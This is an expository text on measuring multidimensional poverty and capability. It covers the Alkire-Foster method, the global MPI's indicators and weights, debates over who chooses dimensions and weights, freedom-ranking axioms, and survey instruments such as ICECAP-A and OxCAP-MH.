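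These two breakdowns help explain the American results. Hispanic adults were 19.8 percent of the sample and 37.5 percent of those below the income poverty line. With k set at two deprivations, they were 46.6 percent of those the Alkire-Foster method counted as poor. The African-American share fell from 20.0 percent of the income-poor to 16.0 percent of those counted as poor by this method. Among Hispanic adults, schooling and health insurance together made up about two-thirds of M0 and income made up 22 percent, so a measure of income alone would have missed much of their disadvantage.

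The breakdown by indicator needs careful interpretation. If Dina became undernourished, her score would rise to 1/2 and she would count as poor. The censored headcount for electricity would then double, even though nobody had lost electricity. Alkire and Foster acknowledge that an indicator's contribution makes sense only after the poor have been identified.

### What M0 leaves out

M0 takes no account of how far someone is below a cutoff. If the schooling cutoff is six years, a person with five years and a person with none have the same deprivation. For indicators with a true zero and equal units, such as years of schooling, Alkire and Foster offer a version that includes depth. It replaces each 1 in the table with the proportional gap (z_j − x_ij)/z_j, so that three years of schooling out of six counts as 0.5. The new measure is

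M1 = H × A × G

where G is the average gap across all the deprivations of the poor. In the Indonesian data, with equal weights and k at two deprivations, G was 0.44 and M1 was 0.071, compared with an M0 of 0.163. Another version, M2, squares the gaps so that a gap of 0.8 counts 16 times as much as a gap of 0.2. Neither version suits an indicator such as whether a household has electricity, which is why official measures mostly use M0.

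M0 also leaves out the deprivations of people who score just under k. Dina has no electricity, but M0 would be the same if she had it. The cutoff also makes M0 jump when someone crosses it. If Emil gets electricity, his score falls to 1/4 and his lack of schooling stops counting, so M0 falls by 0.125. That is twice as much as it would fall if Farah got clean water, and the difference matters to anyone whose performance is judged by M0. Alkire and Foster concede that small changes near a cutoff can have large effects, and point out that the ordinary income headcount has the same defect.

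Among poor people, M0 does not depend on how unequally deprivations are distributed. Two people with scores of 1/2 and 1 add as much to it as two people with 3/4 each. Raising the scores to a power above 1 before averaging would give more weight to people with many deprivations. Alkire and Foster describe this option but prefer to keep M0 neutral, partly because economists have no standard way of measuring how much one deprivation worsens another. Raising the scores to a power would also remove the simple breakdown by indicator.

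The method is less closely tied to capability than its usual description suggests. Alkire and Foster interpret M0 as a measure of "unfreedom", by analogy with Pattanaik and Xu's proposal to measure freedom by counting a person's options. This interpretation holds only if a deprivation shows that the person had no option to avoid it, which is not true of someone who is fasting but could eat.

### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

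The global index applies M0 to the same three dimensions as the HDI, each weighted one third. UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) sets out the index's ten indicators.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any child, or adult under 70, with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | A child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
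| Education | Years of schooling | No member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | A child young enough for class 8 or below is not in school | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Sanitation | It has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Drinking water | It has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
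| Standard of living | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, telephone, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

All ten indicators for a country must come from the same survey. Everyone in a household receives the same score. The current definitions date from a 2018 revision. In the original index, for example, a household needed a member with five years of schooling, and a child's death counted however long ago it had happened. Critics dispute both the choice of indicators and the weights.

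The poverty cutoff is one third. Given the weights, a household can reach it in three basic ways:

- two deprivations in health or education;
- one deprivation in health or education and three in the standard of living;
- all six deprivations in the standard of living.

A family that cooks with dung and has no electricity, toilet, safe water or sound housing scores 5/18 if it owns a radio and a bicycle and has no deprivation in health or education. This is just below the cutoff of one third, so the index does not count the family as poor. The first household in UNDP's worked example is not counted as poor either. It has recently lost a child and cooks with solid fuel, so it scores 1/6 + 1/18 = 22 percent. UNDP partly makes up for this by reporting separately on people with scores from one fifth up to one third, whom it calls vulnerable to poverty. It also classes people with scores of one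 half or more as severely poor, and publishes the variance of scores among the poor as a measure of inequality.

The other three households in that example have scores of 72.2, 38.9 and 50.0 percent. UNDP counts people, not households, so it weights these scores by household size. The four households have 4, 7, 5 and 4 members, so 16 of the 20 people are poor and H is 0.8. Their average score is 0.563, which gives an MPI of 0.450. Across the 108 countries in UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), H is 18.9 percent, or 1.2 billion people.

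The breakdown by indicator can matter more to a government than the total. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues compare Ziguinchor in Senegal with Barisal in Bangladesh, using the original MPI and surveys from 2005 and 2007. The two regions had almost the same MPI, at 0.319 and 0.318, and similar headcounts and intensities. Child mortality contributed 22 percent of the MPI in Ziguinchor and 13 percent in Barisal, while nutrition contributed 5 percent in Ziguinchor and 22 percent in Barisal. In Ziguinchor 53 percent of people were both poor and without safe water, compared with 2 percent in Barisal. A water programme that made sense in Ziguinchor would therefore have done very little to reduce poverty in Barisal.

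## Who chooses the dimensions, indicators and weights

The comparison of Ziguinchor and Barisal takes the ten indicators and their weights as given. If drinking water had carried three times the weight, Ziguinchor would probably have come out poorer than Barisal instead of level with it. The Alkire-Foster method leaves the choice of dimensions, cutoffs and weights to the user, and the people an index describes may reasonably ask who made those choices and why.

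### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a life lacking even one of them is not worthy of human dignity, and that every country's constitution should therefore guarantee all ten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she keeps the entries abstract so that each country can work out the details, and she leaves the list open to revision. She thinks people with different religions and philosophies could endorse the list for their own reasons.

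A fixed list protects people whom their own society would overlook. If the men of a village agree that girls do not need schooling, the girls can appeal to the list. Its main weakness is its authority, which Sen, Robeyns and the philosopher David Crocker say leaves too little for citizens to decide. Rutger Claassen replies that they misunderstand the role of philosophy, since a philosopher can offer a list as one contribution to a democratic debate. That seems a fair description of what philosophers do, but if the list is only a proposal, the village can reject it and the girls lose their protection.

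Nussbaum also rejects trade-offs between the ten capabilities on her list. She holds that they are incommensurable, so no amount of play makes up for poor health, and that the state owes each citizen a minimum of all ten. In measurement, this is close to the union rule, which can count almost everyone as poor when there are many dimensions. Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, cite a study of India with ten dimensions in which the union rule counted 97 percent of people as poor. A government could accept such a figure as the share of citizens to whom it owes more, but it would still need a way to decide whom to help first.

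Sen refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists". He thinks communities should choose through public reasoning, partly to avoid imposing one idea of the good life. He has selected particular capabilities for his own empirical work, so he objects only to a single list for every purpose. He has never explained in detail how a community should choose, which is the main weakness of his position.

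His phrase for what counts, the things people "have reason to value", does not fill the gap. Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko find three readings of it:

- A person has reason to value something if she has concluded, by her own reasoning, that it is valuable.
- She has reason to value whatever she would value after proper reflection or public deliberation.
- She has reason to value whatever is in fact valuable, even if she does not value it herself.

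The last reading again allows a theorist to supply the list. The first stays close to what people already want, so it has the problems of adaptation that Sen himself raised. Sen's talk of public reasoning fits the middle reading best, but that reading needs a procedure, and someone has to set out who takes part and how they decide. Alkire and Foster's ideal is repeated public deliberation, provided it manages inequalities in power and voice. In many villages, managing those inequalities is most of the difficulty.

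### How designers choose in practice

Few designers follow either philosopher closely. Morten Byskov has counted at least 14 methods of selecting capabilities in the literature, many of which combine a principle with some form of consultation. OPHI groups the usual practice into five approaches:

- Ask the people concerned, through public deliberation or a survey of what they regard as necessities.
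- Adopt a list that already has public standing, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- Make assumptions about what people value or should value, from theory or informed guesswork.
- Follow convention, or use the only data available.
- Use evidence about people's values, or about what improves mental health or benefits society.

The available data limited what the global poverty index could include. Ravallion (2010), in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, pointed out that its designers had chosen components to match the HDI and had to take them all from one survey, even though better data existed elsewhere for virtually every component. In her reply the next day, Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, wrote that data constraints were the only reason the index had just three dimensions. She wanted to include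 violence, informal work, disempowerment, and isolation or humiliation because they are important in poor people's lives.

The choice of survey questions also affects the weights. As Alkire and Foster note, choosing one variable out of several gives the others a weight of zero. Cooking fuel has a weight of 1/18 and humiliation has none because the surveys covered fuel but not humiliation, not because anyone decided that humiliation matters less.

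### What changed in 2018, and in India

OPHI and UNDP, the two institutions that compute the global index, decided to revise it in 2018. They wanted to bring it closer to the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments had adopted at the United Nations in 2015, and to take advantage of improvements in the surveys. They changed the definitions of five indicators: child mortality, nutrition, years of schooling, housing and assets. Researchers also assessed 33 possible additions and found none that met their criteria. The weights and the poverty cutoff stayed the same.

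Even so, the new definitions changed who counted as poor. Suppose a household cooks with wood and has no electricity or toilet, which alone gives it a score of 1/6. If its best-educated member left school after five years, that was enough schooling under the old index but not under the new one, so the household's score rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and it now counts as poor. If instead someone in the household has enough schooling but a child died eight years ago, the score falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and the household no longer counts as poor, because only the old index counted a death that long ago.

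Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022), in *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, applied the old and revised versions of the index to the same surveys from 105 countries. Under the new definitions, fewer people were counted as deprived in child mortality, and more were counted as deprived in nutrition, education and housing. The researchers had expected these differences, which came from the new definitions and not from any change in people's lives.

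National indices give governments more freedom. Alkire and Foster point to Mexico, which built its measure around its constitution. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, developed India's national index with OPHI and UNDP. The index keeps the ten global indicators and adds two, maternal health and bank accounts. These additions don't necessarily increase the number of people counted as poor, because each dimension still has a weight of one third and the new indicators take their weight from the old ones. Child mortality drops from 1/6 to 1/12 to make room for maternal health, and each standard-of-living indicator drops from 1/18 to 1/21.

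A household with a recent child death and three deprivations in its standard of living counts as poor on the global index, where it scores 1/3, but not on the Indian index, where it scores 1/12 + 3/21 = 0.23. If it also lacks a bank account and is deprived in maternal health, its Indian score rises to 0.36 and it counts as poor on both. In the 2019 to 2021 survey, 14.96 percent of Indians were poor by the national index and 16.4 percent by the global index, a difference of about 20 million people. The indices also differ in smaller details, so the added indicators may not account for all of this difference.

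### Where weights come from

In *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, Decancq and Lugo (2008) compare six weighting methods and set out three principles, including respect for people's own preferences. The methods below differ mainly in whose judgement they use.

Alkire offers several reasons for the equal weights in the global index: experts broadly support them, the public can understand them, and the HDI's rankings are fairly stable when its weights change. But what counts as equal depends on how the designer groups the indicators. If each of the ten indicators had a weight of 1/10, the standard of living would have 60 percent of the total weight instead of 33, because it has six indicators.

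Weights can be set statistically with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of indicators that varies most from person to person. It tends to give large weights to indicators that move together, such as having electricity and owning a refrigerator. A child's death may be only loosely correlated with the other indicators and so receive a small weight, but that weight doesn't measure how bad the death is.

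A different approach sets each weight by how common the deprivation is. Dutta et al. (2023), in *Endogenous weights and multidimensional poverty*, observe that such weights can rise or fall with the share of people deprived, depending on the designer's moral view. One might think it worse to lack what nearly everyone else has, and so make each weight proportional to the share of people who are not deprived. Suppose two people in ten lack schooling and eight lack clean water. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average deprivation score, counting everyone's deprivations, is

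0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Now a ninth person loses clean water. The weights become 0.89 and 0.11, and the average becomes

0.89 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.28

If the weights change from year to year, measured poverty can fall because somebody lost their water supply. A designer could avoid this by fixing the weights in a base year, but would then have to justify them like any other fixed weights.

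**Expert judgement.** A panel of specialists can think carefully about how each deprivation affects a person's life. But they can all overlook the same things, and few of them are likely to be poor. Their agreement is some evidence that the weights were chosen carefully, but it does not show that poor people would choose the same ones.

A researcher can survey the public, asking people to choose between packages of deprivations, and calculate the weights that best fit their choices. OPHI also lists the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for the chance of a cure, and questions about willingness to pay. Willingness to pay is a risky guide because poor people can offer less money for the same benefit, so richer people's answers can dominate the average.

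Erik Schokkaert has suggested weighting capabilities by how much they contribute to life satisfaction. This avoids asking people about trade-offs directly, but it makes the weights vulnerable to adaptation. If people who never went to school have become as satisfied as everyone else, schooling will get a weight near zero.

**Each person's own preferences.** All of these methods apply the same weights to everyone. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure, equivalent income, that does not. Take a person with income y and health q, and choose a reference level of health q*, such as good health. Her equivalent income y* is the income at which she would be indifferent between

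(y*, q*) and (y, q)

A person's equivalent income is her actual income minus the most she would give up to have good health. Suppose Ines and Jamal each have $10,000 a year and the same chronic illness. Ines would give up $4,000 a year to be well, so her equivalent income is $6,000. Jamal would give up only $1,000, so his is $9,000. The measure reflects their different priorities and gives amounts that an economist can compare. But the comparison depends on the reference level, in this case good health, and people's preferences do not determine what that level should be.

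### Two people and 105 countries

The choice of weights can change which of two people has the higher deprivation score. Gita's household has an undernourished member and a child out of school, and no other deprivations. Hugo's household has five of the six standard-of-living deprivations and no others. The table gives their scores with equal weights on the three dimensions, and with half the weight on the standard of living and a quarter each on health and education.

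| | Equal weights | Half on standard of living |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Hugo | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Poor at a cutoff of one third | Gita only | Hugo only |

If w is the weight on the standard of living and the other two dimensions share the rest equally, Gita scores (1 − w)/2 and Hugo scores 5w/6. Their scores are equal at w = 3/8, only about four percentage points above the official one third. Someone who gave material conditions a weight above 3/8 would send help to Hugo's household instead of Gita's.

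Country rankings are much more stable. Alkire and colleagues used surveys of 8.78 million people to compare 105 countries in pairs, allowing for sampling error. About 95 percent of the comparisons came out the same over a range of plausible poverty cutoffs, and almost 90 percent did under alternative weights. The revised index was, for the most part, at least as stable as the original.

This is good evidence that the broad ranking of countries does not depend on the designers' exact weights. The ranking is stable partly because deprivations overlap. For each indicator, between 81 and 99 percent of the people deprived in it had at least one other deprivation, so moving weight from one indicator to another often leaves it on the same people. Countries also differ greatly in how poor they are. If one country has a lower rate of every deprivation among its poor than another, no choice of weights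 can reverse their order as long as the same people count as poor.

The test has limits, which the paper partly acknowledges. It covers only moderate changes in the weights and cutoff, and leaves extreme ones to other work. It also keeps the same ten indicators, so it cannot show what would happen if violence or humiliation had a weight above zero. The 105 countries make 5,460 pairs, and if the result applied to all of them, the order of more than 500 pairs would still depend on the weights.

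Whether this is robust enough depends on what the index is for. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* treats purpose as a particularly influential choice, ahead of dimensions, cutoffs and weights. A donor comparing countries can rely on most of the ranking, but a ministry using the same index to choose between Gita and Hugo can't rely on that result and should run its own test on households.

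### Ravallion's objection to the weights

Ravallion's complaint about the global poverty index resembles his complaint about the HDI, whose formula implied a price for a year of life. The poverty index adds up different things whose relative value is unknown. It gives a child's death a weight of 1/6, the same as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and a lack of basic assets combined (3/18). Ravallion asked how anyone could defend treating these as equally bad.

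Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, describes the weights of indices like the HDI and the poverty index as "moving parts" that the producer is essentially free to set. He contrasted such indices with household consumption, which the World Bank uses to measure poverty. Consumption also adds up unlike things, such as rice and rent, but it weights them by price. In economic theory, market prices are the right weights under certain conditions, because they reflect what people will give up for one thing to get another. Ravallion does not insist on leaving out everything without a price, and notes that economists can extend a monetary measure of welfare to include life expectancy.

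Ravallion, in *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, argues that the analyst should not set the weights alone. Ideally, they would be consistent with the choices that well-informed poor people would make.

Alkire replied that prices have problems too. Economists have to impute many of them, and Ravallion himself had tested how far his poverty estimates depended on the prices used. Illness, early death and illiteracy may have no price at all, and leaving them out would give them a weight of zero, which is also a judgement. She accepted that the weights were value judgements and, following Sen, regarded this as a strength. Sen thought that weights should remain open to criticism and have reasonable public acceptance, though he did not think a referendum was necessary. Anyone who disagrees with the weights of the global index can recalculate it with different ones.

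Alkire and Foster added that economists tolerate very strange trade-offs in measures they like. If one poor person loses half her income while another gains a few dollars and just reaches the poverty line, the headcount of income poverty falls. That is not an improvement on any reasonable view of welfare, yet the headcount remains the most popular poverty statistic because people understand it. Alkire and Foster also accepted that information on how individuals value each deprivation "can be part of the mix" when a designer sets the weights.

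The point about the headcount is correct, but it defends using imperfect measures and does not support any particular weight. The appeal to openness is stronger. The designers had published every weight, so within weeks of the index's launch Ravallion could calculate what a child's death was worth in it. For the HDI, he had to derive the trade-offs with calculus.

The 2018 revision followed eight years of public argument and changed half the indicators, but it left every weight as it was. That may have been right, since fixed weights make comparisons over time easier. Still, the revision suggests that public debate alone does not bring poor people's valuations into an index. Someone has to ask for those valuations, as Ravallion proposed, and then explain how they used the answers.

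Ravallion and Alkire disagree less about the role of context than they appear to. Ravallion wanted trade-offs debated within each country and for each policy, and Alkire wanted countries to build national indices with their own weights. They still disagree mainly about whether a global index should exist alongside these.

### Do preferences return through the weights?

Suppose a designer takes Ravallion's advice. A sceptic could then argue as follows:

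1. An index that combines dimensions needs weights.
2. Weights that ignore what people value are an imposition.
3. What people value shows up in their preferences.
4. So a legitimate index gets its weights from people's preferences.
5. So it is a measure of preference satisfaction after all, obtained in a roundabout way.

Nussbaum would reject the first step and refuse to combine the dimensions. Someone who accepts the first four steps can still reject the last, because the weights are only one part of the index. The index also records whether a person is undernourished or out of school, and her preferences don't change those facts, so a person with no schooling counts as deprived in schooling even if she is content.

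The weights also work differently from her preferences, since the same weights apply to everyone. The four people in the earlier example valued a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. A survey would give literacy their average, 0.32. If the person who values it at 1/2 loses one unit of health and gains three of literacy, she is better off by her own valuation, because 3 × 1/2 is more than 1. The index falls slightly, because 3 × 0.32 is 0.96, whereas a measure of her preference satisfaction would have to rise.

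So a measure with survey weights does differ from preference satisfaction, but adaptation can still affect the weights. In a hypothetical survey of 100 women, forty would give schooling a weight of 0.4, and the other sixty, who grew up believing that school was not for them, would give it 0.1. The average is 0.22. A woman who has stopped wanting an education still counts as deprived, which is an improvement on asking whether she is satisfied. But the lowered expectations of the sixty have nearly halved the weight of schooling for everybody, including the women who still want it.

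Equivalent income is closer to preference satisfaction, and adaptation affects it more directly. It ignores mood: if Ines became more cheerful but would still give up $4,000 to be well, her equivalent income would stay at $6,000. Sen's cheerful disabled man would therefore not seem well off merely because of his temperament. But suppose Jamal would pay so little for good health because he has been ill all his life and cannot imagine anything else. His equivalent income is then $3,000 higher than Ines's, although they have the same income and the same illness. If the same weights applied to both, they would have the same score.

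A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. Individual weights reflect real differences in what people want, but also whatever deprivation has done to those wants. Common weights limit the effect of any one person's adaptation, but they also override priorities that are simply unusual. Asking people after they have had information and time to deliberate might reduce both errors. Ravallion's appeal to well-informed choices and the middle reading of Sen's "reason to value" both suggest this approach, even though Ravallion and Sen start from very different views of welfare.

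Deliberating about weights cannot add a missing indicator to the list. If a survey asks people to divide 100 points among ten indicators, none of which is humiliation, their answers will give humiliation no weight, whatever they think of it. The designer also cannot always tell whether people place a low value on something because they have adapted to going without it. In the survey of 100 women, the designer can respond by calculating the index with schooling weighted at 0.22 and again at 0.4. If the results that matter are the same, nobody has to settle whether the sixty women have adapted. If they differ, the designer should publish both and explain which one the policy relies on.

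## Measuring what people could do, not only what they do

A designer's weights apply only to what a survey records. Sen's example of fasting and starving shows how much that can leave out. Suppose Kamal has eaten very little for weeks because of a religious fast, and Leo because of a famine. They weigh the same, and a nurse would find both undernourished, so they have the same functioning. But their capability differs, because Kamal could start eating this evening and Leo could not.

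Most people would say that Leo is worse off. *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al‐Janabi, 2017) gives this as one of several reasons for wanting information on capability. Another is that governments cannot directly produce good health, play or love, and can only give people the opportunity for them. Choosing between real options also lets people shape their own lives and develop their judgement.

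### What the two main indices record

Neither the Human Development Index nor the global poverty index could distinguish between Kamal and Leo. The table sorts their fourteen indicators by what each one records.

| Index | Indicator | Records |
|---|---|---|
| HDI | Life expectancy | Functioning |
| HDI | Mean years of schooling | Functioning |
| HDI | Expected years of schooling | Functioning (current enrolment, projected forward) |
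| HDI | Income per head | Resource |
| MPI | Nutrition | Functioning |
| MPI | Child mortality | Functioning |
| MPI | Years of schooling | Functioning |
| MPI | School attendance | Functioning |
| MPI | Cooking fuel | Functioning (what the household cooks with, not what it could cook with) |
| MPI | Drinking water | Resource, with a limit on the distance to it |
| MPI | Sanitation, electricity, housing, assets | Resources |

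Someone could reasonably move an entry or two, since schooling is also a means to later opportunities. But however they are sorted, none of the fourteen records an opportunity directly. The water indicator comes closest, because it includes one conversion factor, the time needed to fetch water. It would still miss a woman whose neighbours keep her from the well because of her caste.

Indicators of functioning tend to overstate deprivation, because they can count people as deprived when they have chosen to go without. Indicators of resources tend to understate it, because they can count a disabled man as having sanitation when he cannot get to the toilet.

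### Why not count the options?

The direct approach would be to list each person's options and compare the lists. This is easy when one list contains the other, as Ana's contained Bea's. For all other cases a statistician needs a rule, and Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for one that satisfied three plausible conditions:

- **No choice.** Two people who each have a single option have equal freedom of choice, namely none.
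- **Some choice.** Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, does not change which set offers more freedom.

Take four different options a, b, c and d.

1. By the no-choice condition, {a} and {c} are equal. Add b to both, and by independence {a, b} and {c, b} are equal.
2. {b} and {d} are equal too. Add c to both, and {c, b} and {c, d} are equal.
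3. So {a, b} and {c, d} are equal, whatever the four options are.

Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The some-choice condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones. The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is therefore by number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu call "naive".

Counting people's options is a poor way to measure their freedom. Suppose Mina can work as a fruit picker on any of ten neighbouring farms, all with the same pay and conditions, while Nora can pick fruit on one of those farms or train as a nurse. Mina has ten options and Nora has two, but hardly anyone would say that Mina has more freedom to decide how to live. Sen's own example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the eradication of malaria. It clearly improves what people are able to do and be, but it doesn't increase the number of options,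 because people lose the "option" of living in a malarial area.

Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the independence condition was the reason their ranking only counts options. Under that condition, if {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, adding a red car to both must leave them equal, yet a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakened the conditions one at a time. Even if independence applies only when options are added, and an extra option is only required not to reduce freedom, the remaining rankings still depend only on the number of options, though options beyond some ceiling may not count. Foster concludes that the main cause is instead the no-choice condition, which says that all single-option sets offer equal freedom.

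This condition is also the easiest to give up when measuring capability. It treats Leo, whose only option is to go hungry, as equal to someone whose only option is a comfortable life. The two may have equal freedom of choice in a narrow sense, but they cannot be equally well off.

### Allowing for difference

A natural fix is to count similar options as one, which gives Mina one option and Nora two. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking of this kind. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) objects that options can be more or less similar. A ranking that treats them only as similar or not may find that a blue train and a red bus offer exactly as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

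The next idea, measuring how far apart the options are, leads to a contradiction. Under this measure, an extra option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option a person already has. An example uses holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. It starts with the sets {1} and {4}, which offer equal freedom by the no-choice condition.

1. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}.
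2. Add the two-week holiday to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so the order stays the same and {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}.
3. Now start again from {1} and {4}, but add the two-week holiday first. It is further from 4, so {2, 4} offers more than {1, 2}.
4. Add the three-week holiday, which is again one week from the nearest member of each. Now {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}.

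Adding the options in a different order has reversed the result. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction when he uses the distance to the furthest member instead. He notes that other theories of diversity avoid the problem, so the contradiction does not rule out measuring variety. But variety would not be enough for the capability approach. Begging is very different from picking fruit, yet adding it to Mina's options would do little for her.

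### Valuing the options

Economists traditionally value a set of options by its best option. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this method, she is as well off when engineering is the only career open to her as when she chooses it from a wide range. The options she turns down add no value, so the method measures only what she achieves.

They do count if nobody yet knows what she will want. In one approach that Foster describes, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might come to have. Nora's set then ranks above Mina's, provided that the person could not come to prefer one farm over another. If Mina might want to work on the seventh farm because her sister is there, neither set ranks above the other. If every possible preference counts, the rule can compare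 two sets only when one contains the other, as with Ana and Bea.

Kenneth Arrow's version assigns probabilities to the preferences, so it can always rank the sets. Suppose each woman is equally likely to turn out to prefer picking fruit or nursing. A woman who prefers picking values it at 6 and nursing at 2, while one who prefers nursing values picking at 4 and nursing at 9. Mina's set is then worth (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and Nora's is worth (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. If both were certain to prefer picking, each set would be worth 6.

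All of this depends on preferences, which adaptation can affect here too. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. In a ranking based on whether his favourite option is available, the closures make him less free under his original preferences, but not under his adapted ones.

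Several economists have proposed using only the preferences that Bob could reasonably hold, which again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable. Costella would keep Bob's actual preferences but use them as information about whether an option helps him express himself. On this view, choosing to farm is valuable partly because he could have turned down something meaningfully different. This seems a good account of what Bob has lost, even if he no longer minds. But it covers only one value of freedom, and a statistician would still have to work out which differences are meaningful to him.

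A full valuation needs a list of the lives open to each person, the value of each of those lives, and a decision about whose preferences determine that value. No national survey collects anything like this. Researchers have instead asked people about their opportunities in a few areas of life.

### Asking people what they can do

The economist Paul Anand and his colleagues began with existing survey questions. Some of these recorded functionings. For example, the researchers used whether a person had been assaulted as an indicator of the capability to avoid bodily harm, and whether she used her imagination as an indicator of the capability for reasoning. Other questions came closer to measuring opportunity. *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers have developed more than 50 indicators from the British Household Panel Survey, including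 whether people can eat certain foods and access family planning.

Health economists have written new questionnaires to measure capability. One of them, ICECAP-A, is based on interviews with British adults. Its five questions cover how far a person is able to feel settled and secure; have love, friendship and support; be independent; achieve and progress; and have enjoyment and pleasure. Each question has four possible answers. For example, a person can say she is able to achieve and progress in all, many, a few or no aspects of her life. The developers surveyed the British public to estimate how much each answer should count, so a person's own priorities do not affect her score. Scores run from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

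OxCAP-MH, for people with mental illness, has 16 questions on matters such as accommodation, safety, discrimination, friendship and self-expression. Every answer scores from 1 to 5 and every question has equal weight, so the total lies between 16 and 80. *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement* gives the conversion to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (total − 16) / 64

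A person who gives the second-best answer to every question has a total of 64 and scores 75. Only some of the questions are about opportunity, such as whether she is able to meet friends and relatives. Others cover whether she loses sleep over worry and whether her health affects her daily activities. A low score may therefore reflect how she is, what she can do, or both.

Researchers have tested both questionnaires fairly thoroughly. *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion*, a systematic review, found that ICECAP-A gives similar results when people answer it twice, and that its scores agree reasonably well with those of EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. Researchers first validated OxCAP-MH in England with people who had severe mental disorders, and by 2022 they had also validated it in German, Luganda, Hungarian and Chinese. For the German version, *Measuring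 broader wellbeing in mental health services* used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to move together. All the EQ-5D questions fell into one group with some of the OxCAP-MH questions, and the other OxCAP-MH questions formed a second group, so OxCAP-MH covers health and something more.

These tests don't settle the main question, which is whether a questionnaire measures capabilities. EQ-5D mostly measures functionings, such as whether people have trouble walking. A questionnaire could agree with it, give stable results and cover more of life without recording any difference between what people do and what they could do.

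Al-Janabi tested this by changing ICECAP-A to ask each question twice, once about what people are able to do and once about what they actually do. He added this version to a postal survey of British families in which someone had had meningitis, and 943 people gave usable answers. Three quarters of the survey's respondents were women and 45 percent had a degree, so they were not typical of the country.

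- In 86 percent of the 4,637 pairs of answers, capability and functioning were at the same level.
- In 12 percent, capability was higher, nearly always by a single level.
- In 2 percent, functioning was higher, which is logically impossible.

Among people who answered every question, 34 percent reported higher capability than functioning in at least one area of life. The gap was most common for achievement (17 percent of people) and least common for love and friendship (8 percent). Some answers were impossible because they put functioning above capability. If people made the opposite mistake equally often, roughly 15 percent of the reported gaps would be mistakes too.

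Answers about what people can do and what they actually do may so often match because people usually do about as much as they can, or because they do not distinguish the two questions. Interviews suggest that both happen. In 2010 Al-Janabi and colleagues asked 34 British adults to think aloud as they filled in ICECAP-A and EQ-5D. One participant said she could be independent in many things but was probably independent in only a few, most likely by choice, which is the distinction the questionnaire relies on. But the word "can" confused others when the subject was love and friendship. One man wondered whether the question was about deserving love, gave up, and answered according to how much love he had.

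Most answers had no problems. Raters found clear errors in 3.5 percent of ICECAP-A answers and 5.9 percent of EQ-5D answers, though people struggled more often with ICECAP-A before reaching a suitable answer. These results show that many people can answer such questions, but there were too few participants to show how often people in general answer them as intended.

Even perfect answers would describe each area of life separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but could not do both. If asked about work and then about family, she could truthfully answer "able" both times. A capability set consists of combinations, and five separate answers do not show which combinations are possible.

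### Have the answers adapted too?

Adaptation is a problem for these questionnaires too, since people who expect little may report that they can do everything they can imagine doing. Sen's best-known evidence comes from India, where life expectancy has long been much higher in Kerala than in Bihar, yet people in Kerala have reported far more illness. This is probably because better-educated people with access to doctors recognise more of what is wrong with them. Relying on the reports alone would have meant sending help to Kerala when Bihar needed it more.

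There is less evidence on reports of opportunity. Adaptation was a theme in the think-aloud interviews. One pensioner, who thought of achievement and progress as belonging to earlier years, found it awkward to say whether he could "achieve and progress". If he answers that he can achieve little, he may be describing a real lack of opportunity or his idea of the role of old people. If he decides that gardening is now enough of an achievement, his score goes up. Adaptation could therefore raise or lower scores.

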